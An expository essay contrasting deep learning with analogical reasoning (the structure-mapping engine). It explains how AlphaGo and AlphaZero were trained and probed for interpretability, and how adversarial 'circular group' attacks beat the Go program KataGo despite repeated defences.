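# Learning from large datasets and reasoning by analogy from a few examples in AI systems

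## The 2016 contrast between AlphaGo and reasoning by analogy

Deep learning and analogical reasoning are two ways for a computer to handle new cases. In deep learning, engineers train a network of simple numerical units on a very large number of examples until it rarely makes errors. A program that reasons by analogy stores known cases as statements about how things relate to one another, and handles a new case by finding a stored one with the same pattern of relations. Today's language models and the strongest Go programs are built with deep learning. Analogical reasoning in AI grew out of psychology, and its supporters have long held that it is closer to how people learn.

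In June 2016, three months after Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, Northwestern University's engineering school announced a new version of the structure-mapping engine (SME). SME simulates the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, and the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus led the work. Northwestern Engineering's *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy* (2016) described AlphaGo as a typical deep learning system that learns from "massive amounts of data", and contrasted it with people and SME-based programs, which often learn from far fewer examples. According to the release, an SME-based program needed only "a handful of stories" to make moral decisions as people do in psychological experiments.

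The comparison was loose. AlphaGo played Go and the moral program judged moral dilemmas, so nobody had measured the two methods on the same task. Success was also measured differently, by whether AlphaGo beat human players and whether the moral program's judgments matched people's.

In *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, a review of four decades of work on the program, Gentner and Forbus (2025) still hold that learning by analogy has three advantages over deep learning: it is incremental, needs less data, and produces models that people can inspect. Understanding these advantages requires knowing roughly how the two kinds of program work.

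### What the two kinds of program do

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input, say a Go position, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The units of the next layer do the same with what they receive, and the last layer gives the output, perhaps a score for every possible move. ("Deep" just means that there are many layers.) At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training compares the output for one example with the right answer, expresses the difference as a single number, the error *L*, and works out for each weight *w* how *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. Then it shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

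new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small step size. Each step changes very little, so the network becomes good only because the computer repeats it over a great many examples. What the network has learned is spread over all the weights, and few individual weights correspond to anything a person could put into words. Gentner and Forbus call deep learning "offline" because engineers usually finish training before anyone uses the network, and the weights then stay fixed.

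Gentner and Forbus give a small example of analogy: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." The first sentence is the base, the known case, and the second is the target, the new one. The relation *chase* occurs in both, so the two chasings match. The participants then pair off by role, Fido with Fluffy as the chaser and Fluffy with Squeaky as the one chased. Fluffy in the base does not match Fluffy in the target, despite the shared name, because each participant may have only one partner. Suppose the base also includes the fact that Fluffy hid because Fido was after her. The analogy then suggests that Squeaky hid too, which is called a candidate inference. It may be false (perhaps there was nowhere to hide), so something outside the analogy has to check it.

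The program needed only one stored case to make a prediction in that example, and a second case can be added later without changing the first. These two facts support the claims about data and incremental learning. The claim about inspection is based on the output, since a person can read which items the program matched and which statement it carried over. Interpretability, the degree to which people can find out why a system gave its output, is clearly higher here than with a few billion weights. However, the list of matches explains only why the program paired two stories, not why someone described them in those terms, and a different description might have led to a different match.

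A system generalises when it does well on inputs that were not among its examples. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder because the new inputs differ systematically from those examples, as when a network trained on daytime photographs is given photographs taken at night. Sample efficiency is how few examples a system needs to reach a given level of performance.

### Three counts instead of one

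It is hard to count the examples a system learns from, because systems can need few examples of a task for quite different reasons. A large language model shown three solved puzzles may solve a fourth, and by one count it learned from three examples. But it was also pretrained on trillions of words, some of which may have contained puzzles of the same type. An analogy program may do as well from the same three puzzles with no pretraining, but only after researchers have spent months deciding how to describe a puzzle to it.

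There are three things to count. Examples of the task are the cases of it that a system is given, such as solved puzzles, judged dilemmas, or Go positions with the expert's move. Earlier training data is everything the system was trained on before that, usually in much larger amounts and not chosen for any particular task. Hand-built knowledge is what people put in directly, such as rules, a vocabulary of relations, a database of facts, or a way of dividing a picture into objects. Hand-built knowledge is easy to leave out because, unlike the other two, it has no natural unit. One can count facts, rules, or hours of work, but the numbers will not be comparable from one program to the next.

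The three do not divide neatly between the two sides of the 2016 contrast. Gentner and Forbus acknowledge that people mostly coded the input by hand in earlier work with SME, but they write that language, vision or reasoning systems have produced most of it for the past two decades. Some of those systems contain deep networks. The study they cite for the claim that analogy needs less data is a hybrid, in which deep learning handles part of the vision and passes the result on. The analogical part may well need few examples, but the system also depends on the data used earlier to train the deep network.

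A program that works on explicit statements can also need a lot of data. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) cite Watson, the IBM system that beat top human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to show that symbolic systems can learn. Watson's performance depended partly on a knowledge base that IBM's software had compiled by parsing every sentence of Wikipedia, several encyclopedias and many literary works. The example does show that symbolic systems can learn, but it also shows that being symbolic and learning from few examples are separate properties.

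### How much data a person gets

People show that learning from few examples is possible, and both the 2016 release and the 2025 review cite them as evidence. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimates the gap between people and AI models. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words over the roughly 100,000 waking hours before adulthood (eighteen years at fifteen hours a day). Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the gap close to a millionfold, which corresponds to a training set of about 200 trillion tokens.

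Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, had estimated the human figure more carefully in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He took a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech around a child, or about 200 million words by age twenty. Ten to fifteen years of heavy reading could raise the total to 400 million. Children in places where adults speak to them little may hear a tenth as much speech, and without reading they would reach only some 30 million by twenty. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-scale training texts in many languages, puts English learners below 100 million words from infancy to maturity. Patel's 200 million is therefore well within the range, and the human figure is uncertain by a factor of about ten. The figure for models has changed much more. Frank compared people with GPT-3, trained on 500 billion tokens,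 and with models trained on a few trillion, and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. The gap has widened since then because training sets have grown.

Frank said in 2023 that a model trained on only as much language as a child receives would produce incoherent autocompletion at best. That now looks too harsh, at least for grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from children between 6 and 36 months old, and their scores on grammar tests improved acceptably with more data. On tests of meaning and world knowledge, they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. However, the transcripts contain only words and leave out what the children saw.

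One standard objection to the comparison is that sensory input counts too. A forum post, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, puts human input at about 5 petabytes a year and converts this to some 1,000 trillion tokens, far more than any language model of the time had received. Patel estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person senses before adulthood. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least ten thousand, which suggests that nobody knows how to convert sensory experience into tokens. Patel's better reply to the objection is that blind people and deaf people lack a whole channel of this data but are as intelligent as anyone else. This shows that no single sense is indispensable, but not that a mind could do without all of them at once, since a blind child still handles objects and hears where they fall.

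The other standard objection is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the brain. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store something like a brain's pretrained weights. It holds about three gigabytes, of which 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. Frank describes a more modest possibility, in which infants start with some core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brain wiring that makes certain things quick to learn. A small genome could hold that, and Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, makes a similar point in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, saying that today's AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", whereas people are intelligent about simple things from the beginning.

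Patel also takes up a technical objection, that larger models learn more from each example and the brain is simply larger. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the error of language models while working on one named Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that remains however large both become. In a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large network would eliminate the *N* term, so the *D* term could double without raising the error. With β at about 0.28, doubling that term means dividing *D* by 2^(1/0.28), or roughly 12. Patel estimates about a tenfold reduction in data, far less than the gap of 50,000 times or more. Infinite size is far outside the range over which anyone has fitted the formula, so the argument depends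 on the formula holding there. For size alone to close the gap, the estimated reduction would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Frank also points to two differences besides the number of words. Children get much of their language in conversation with adults, who simplify it and respond to them. Researchers also tend to test children on simple tasks with plenty of help, and models on hard ones, so part of the apparent gap may come from the tests. Frank does not expect fairer tests to eliminate the gap.

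Of the three counts, only the number of task examples is small for a child who picks up a new board game at school. The child has had perhaps one explanation and one round of play. The child's earlier data includes tens of millions of words and an unknown quantity of sights and sounds, and evolution supplied something comparable to hand-built knowledge.

### What the small number does not settle

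Researchers who agree that the gap exists still disagree about what explains it. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues published a critique of deep learning as a model of the human mind. In one reply, *Evidence from machines that learn and think like people*, Forbus and Gentner (2017) accepted that deep learning systems were brittle and needed vastly more examples than people do, and that human thought relies heavily on structured descriptions of how things are related. But they disagreed with Lake's group about what people do with those descriptions, and argued that the central process is comparing one case with another. They also argued that everyday knowledge of physics is qualitative, and rejected the idea that people run numerical simulations in their heads. In their view, someone who sees a leaning stack of plates knows that more weight on one side makes it tip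 that way, without needing to calculate a trajectory.

People can learn from few examples, but this alone does not show that they learn by analogy, and a program that copies human analogy does not automatically learn from as few examples as people do. Each system has to be assessed separately. The assessment should cover how many examples of the task the system received, how much earlier data it used, and how much people built in by hand. It should also cover what kinds of new input the system can still handle, how it fails, and whether anyone can find out why it gave a particular answer, right or wrong.

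## How AlphaGo learned Go, and what people can learn from such networks

AlphaGo, the program that Northwestern's 2016 release contrasted with reasoning by analogy, plays only Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, players score points for the parts of the board they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

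No computer can play Go by trying every possible continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a position offers about 250 legal moves and that a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes 250^150 possible games, or roughly 10^360. A program can reduce the search by examining only plausible moves, and by stopping well before the end of the game to estimate who is winning. In AlphaGo, a policy network suggests the moves and a value network makes the estimate.

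### Learning from human games and from self-play

The policy network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind's researchers first trained it to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an internet Go server. They held back a million of these positions for testing, and the network predicted the human move in 57.0 per cent of them. The best earlier program had managed 44.4 per cent.

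Next, the network played against earlier versions of itself. Self-play produces training data without any human players, because the rules settle who won. For every move *a* that the network had made in a position *s*, the training program shifted the weights *ρ* in proportion to

*z* × ∂ log *p*(*a*|*s*) / ∂*ρ*

Here *p*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gave to the move, and *z* is +1 if it went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. Moves from won games therefore become slightly more probable, and moves from lost games become slightly less probable. Bad moves in a won game are also rewarded, but bad moves occur more often in losses, so over many games the good moves become more probable. After 1.28 million games, the new network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version that had learned only from people.

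The value network estimates the result of a game from a given position, as a single number on the same scale from −1 to +1. The researchers first trained it on the human games, but it failed to generalise. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. More positions from the same games would have had the same flaw, so the team generated more than 30 million games of self-play and took just one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

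### How the search picks a move

During a game, AlphaGo uses both networks inside a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible continuations one at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the search has already examined, until it arrives at a position that it has not. At every step on the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

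*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *u*(*s*,*a*), where *u*(*s*,*a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √(Σ *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried move *a* in position *s*. *P* is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave to the move. *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the sum under the root is the total for all moves *b* in that position. The constant *c*, which was 5 in AlphaGo, sets how much the search explores. The bonus *u* is large for a move that the policy network favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries that move more often.

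Suppose a position has two possible moves and the search has run 36 simulations through it, so that the square root is 6.

| | *P* | *N* | *Q* | *u* | *Q* + *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.6 | 29 | 0.3 | 5 × 0.6 × 6 / 30 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Move B | 0.4 | 7 | 0.1 | 5 × 0.4 × 6 / 8 = 1.5 | 1.6 |

The next simulation tries B because the search has hardly visited it yet, even though A has the better average and the higher prior. If B's average stays at 0.1, the search tries it eight times in all and then goes back to A. If those tries turn out well, B's *Q* rises and the search keeps visiting B.

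When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it both with the value network and by having a small, fast policy play the game out to the end. The fast policy predicts human moves only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses the average to update *Q* for every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move with the most visits.

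The search makes AlphaGo much stronger. The policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, while the complete program on one machine had a rating of 2,890. A lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games. AlphaGo therefore combines deep learning with a hand-written algorithm, which checks the networks' guesses by working through explicit positions under exact rules. A candidate inference from an analogy similarly has to be checked by something outside the analogy.

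AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only on human games than with the stronger version improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

### What AlphaGo Zero needed without human games

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which starts with random weights and random play. One network gives both the move probabilities *p* and the value *v*. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and the visit counts from the search give a second set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than the network's own. Training then reduces the error

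*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is small when the network predicted the winner, and the second is smallest when its move probabilities match those from the search. A better network makes the next round of searches better, and those searches give the network better probabilities to match.

| Training | Human data | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|
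| AlphaGo, policy network | 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games | 1.28 million |
| AlphaGo, fast policy | 8 million positions | none |
| AlphaGo, value network | none directly | over 30 million, one position from each |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | none | 4.9 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | none | 29 million |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee Sedol. A version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had started from human games and used some hand-made features. The team also trained an identical network only to predict human moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

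The table shows that the original AlphaGo generated almost all of the "massive amounts of data" mentioned in the 2016 release, with human games making up only about half a per cent of the total. Training without human games still took a lot of data. Someone who plays five games a day for fifty years plays about 91,000 games, and even the three-day run used more than fifty times as many.

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples partly because of what its designers built in. Silver and colleagues list the parts that would have to be replaced for a different game. The program has the exact rules, so it can compute the result of any sequence of moves and score any finished game. Its input has the shape of the board. The training data includes rotations and reflections, because a Go position has the same value in all eight orientations, and the program always represents the board from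 the point of view of the player to move. The search is also hand-written. The original AlphaGo had more help, including a count of the empty points next to each group and a test for a common capturing sequence called a ladder. Without this help, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

By the three counts in the previous section, AlphaGo Zero had an enormous number of task examples, no earlier training data, and a small amount of hand-built knowledge that contributed a lot. The rules of Go were the most important part of that knowledge, because a program that can simulate its task perfectly can produce as many labeled examples as its owners are willing to pay for. Most tasks outside games, such as resolving a moral dilemma, have no comparable rules for scoring an answer.

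### The match against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo with larger networks than the published one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. One move by each player became famous.

With its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators by placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players usually go in such a position. DeepMind said afterwards that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. The search rule makes such a move hard to choose, because with a prior of 0.0001, an untried move has a bonus of only 0.05 even after 10,000 simulations of other moves. It can be chosen only if its few early simulations go very well. AlphaGo won the game, and the move is the standard example of a program going beyond the human games it started from.

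In the fourth game Lee, who was behind, wedged a stone between AlphaGo's in the centre with move 78, and AlphaGo replied badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted during the game that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70 per cent at move 79 and dropped only around move 87, although the position had been getting worse in between. AlphaGo then played a series of poor moves and resigned. The value network outputs only an expected result, without a measure of its reliability, so the people watching could not have known from the estimate that it was wrong.

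### New positions of the same game

Nearly every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, so AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee by looking up stored answers. Both networks also generalised to unseen positions in tests, but those positions came from the same sources as the training positions, and the rules were always the same. Later programs much stronger than AlphaGo lost to opponents who steered them into positions that self-play had rarely produced.

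What AlphaGo learned depended on the rules used in training, even the number of extra points given to White. The researchers had trained the value network with 7.5 points, so they kept that number when they tested the program against opponents who began with extra stones, although the usual handicap rules drop these points.

AlphaZero is a more general successor to AlphaGo. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The same learning method worked for all three games, but the learned weights do not transfer between them. AlphaZero's chess network takes an 8 by 8 board as input and has outputs for knight moves and pawn promotions, so it cannot process a Go position. Each game needs its own network, trained on millions of games of self-play. A chess player who takes up shogi already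 knows ideas such as trapping the king, and programs that learn games by analogy try to reuse knowledge in a similar way.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

People can read part of AlphaGo's decision directly. Silver and colleagues published the search record for one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, including the estimated value of each candidate move, the share of simulations that went to each, and the continuation the search visited most. Fan Hui answered with a different move, but said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. Such a record shows which continuation AlphaGo predicted, but not why the value network rated the resulting position highly. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the network.

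Most of this research is on chess, where centuries of theory and decades of programming have given many ideas precise definitions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether human chess concepts appear in a network that had never been trained on human games. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones came from the conventional chess engine Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves.

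They took positions from 100,000 human games, fed them to AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 activations, or unit outputs, after each of its 20 blocks of layers. Then they trained a probe for each concept, which is a weighted sum of the activations that tries to reproduce the concept's value. Most of the weights had to be zero, so that the probe could do little calculation of its own. For concepts with a range of values, they typically fitted the probe on 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others by

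*r*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The researchers also probed the raw input and tried to predict random numbers, to check that the probes were detecting something the network had computed.

After 64,000 of the million training steps, Stockfish's overall score for a position could be predicted from AlphaZero's tenth and later blocks with an *r*² above 0.75. Many human concepts began to be predictable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. The team also used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation. Piece count explained most of that evaluation early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

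Some concepts hardly appeared, especially ones about pawns. AlphaZero might do without them, or the probe might be too simple, since information about pawns could be spread over more activations than the probe could use. The probe's errors could also be informative. In the 12 extreme cases where it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search will find it, while AlphaZero's network apparently already takes the capture into account.

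Probes have two large limits. They can find only concepts that somebody has already defined, and they show only correlation. A probe may succeed because the network represents something that usually accompanies the concept, and even if the network does represent the concept itself, it may not affect the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

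Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They started with positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one continuation to another, and assumed that some concept lay behind the preference. If *z*⁺ stands for the network's activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along the rejected one, they looked for a list of numbers *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

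*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step of the two lines. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.) In some cases the preferred line avoids something, and then the inequality is reversed.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe how they filtered the candidates in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a candidate, and kept the candidate only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's move more often in other positions of that type. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A novelty test, which compared AlphaZero's games with human games, removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

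Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the lines that AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
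| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three attempted 12 puzzles in each round and the fourth attempted 16. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The difficulty of the puzzles may also have varied between rounds, and because all four players studied AlphaZero's lines, we can't tell how much they would have improved with ordinary practice. The results are encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the concepts can be taught.

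The individual puzzles give a better idea of what the players may have learned. In one, the grandmaster immediately developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn advance, then brought it back. The advanced pawn left a weakness near Black's king, which in one line justified giving up the queen four moves later. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and solved two of four new ones afterwards. On another concept, valuing space over material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps out of habit.

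The grandmasters received a handful of examples. The researchers write that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and they describe one only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board. The method therefore teaches an ability without putting it into words. It also relies on people who can learn from four positions because they have studied chess all their lives. Someone without that background would probably see only four strange moves. The method can't explain any move on request, since its filters discard nearly every candidate concept. It also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the network's activations, so it would miss concepts stored in a more complicated form.

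### Look-ahead without a search

Other researchers have tried to find out how a network calculates, not just which concepts it contains. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They used its policy network without the tree search. Such a network might rely on rules of thumb about what good moves look like, or it might have learned to consider future moves within a single pass from input to output.

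The team selected tactical puzzles with one best line, where the first move is hard to judge without seeing what follows. They then replaced the network's activations at one square with activations from a different position and measured how much the output changed. Replacing activations at the squares where future moves of the best line would land had unusually large effects. Certain parts of the network also carried information from the square of the third move (the player's next turn) back to the square of the first. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. The interventions go beyond the earlier work with probes because they show that the network uses this information to choose its move. The 92 per cent figure applies only to positions where Leela finds a single best line, so it is little evidence of how well the probe would work in quiet positions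 with many reasonable plans.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the same network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines at once. How much it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position. This makes the finding harder to use, because a network that can look ahead may not have done so before a particular move.

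*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, which Leela gets wrong even though the right move gains favour partway through the network. The study repeated the interventions and probes of Jenner and colleagues to test whether the look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally until something else in the network overrules it. It concluded that learned preferences override the look-ahead. A researcher who found only the look-ahead in such a puzzle would therefore wrongly predict that Leela plays the right move.

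## Attacks that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, and many professionals use it to analyse their games. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a tree search, but it trains far more efficiently. Some of this efficiency comes from extra outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point, and some from hand-made inputs, such as a mark on stones that a ladder could capture. By 2022 its strongest network could play like a top-100 European player without any search, and with search it was much stronger than any human.

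In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their method is an adversarial attack, which uses an input or strategy chosen to make a system fail.

### Training an opponent for one program

The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it had no access to the weights, which stayed fixed throughout.

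The attacker started with random weights and played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its tree search differed from the usual one in taking KataGo's simulated moves from KataGo's policy network. This network predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, and less well when it searches. A random player would lose every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and then gradually gave KataGo more search.

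The first attacker used 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost every game.

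They trained a second attacker against this protected version, with about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It found a different weakness, and the attack also worked when they removed the rule. KataGo's search is measured in visits per move, each roughly one simulation. The second attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo already plays well above human level. In tests of 50 games each, it won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

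The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. The team also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had roughly a beginner's rank. In these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

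### The circular group on the board

A group's liberties are the empty points that an opponent must fill to capture it. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move, played Black against the attacker.

White's opening moves were so poor that KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, White started to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, meaning that Black could capture it whenever necessary. White played most of its other moves near the edge and let Black take the centre. From move 74, White slowly surrounded the black stones that were surrounding the small white group. These black stones formed a ring, with White both inside and outside it. Black could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before White's move 189. After that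 move, Black could no longer save the ring and lost the game.

A person can see the danger by asking which group will run out of liberties first. The white group inside the ring has few liberties and no way to get more, so Black can capture it and make the ring safe. Tseng, McLean and colleagues write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that even an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often drops sharply only one move before White captures the ring. AlphaGo's estimate was similarly slow to fall after Lee Sedol's move 78, but in that game the winning move was hard for people to find too.

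The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in one position by changing the colour of a single stone. This hardly affected the score and didn't affect the best move or which groups would survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the clearest differences were in a few groups of units at layer 26 of about 40, and later training on circular positions changed the same units, but the error may begin in an earlier layer.

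### A person using the same plan

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the plan without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a customised KataGo. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open program, at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used circular attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

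The attacking program won less often against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Any win is notable for a player of beginner strength. But Pelrine's version of the plan transferred much better, probably because he could adapt it to each opponent, while the program still chose its moves based on how KataGo would reply.

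### Three defences and new attacks on them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from circular positions. He later added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks.

Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. The last column of the table shows the attacker's total training compute as a percentage of the compute used for the network under attack.

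| Network under attack | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new circular attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new circular attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
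| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | original, fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The 10 per cent in the first row replaces the earlier estimate of 14. The last figure is large because it includes the original attacker's training, while the transformer itself had relatively little. The fine-tuning alone took less compute than training the transformer.)

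In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because recapturing would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves. The attack becomes much weaker above about 1,000 visits, while some of the circular attacks still work at 65,536.

In each round of the nine-round experiment, extra training quickly taught KataGo to beat the latest attacker more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits. But the attackers kept finding new versions of the ring, with a different size, location or group inside. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. A shortage of examples can't fully explain why KataGo remained vulnerable, since 18 per cent of its training games in each round were against an attacker. Finding the attacks took 18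 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

More data might eventually protect KataGo from these attacks. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on the retrained KataGo took more compute, and thought that with much more of this training they might take too much to be practical. The separately trained attacker in the table also won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. But KataGo's own later networks don't show steady progress. By May 2024, KataGo had received 4.7 times as much training on circular positions as a year earlier, yet the best attack on it won more often and used a smaller share of compute. The attackers also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives little reason to expect that the next batch of positions will be enough.

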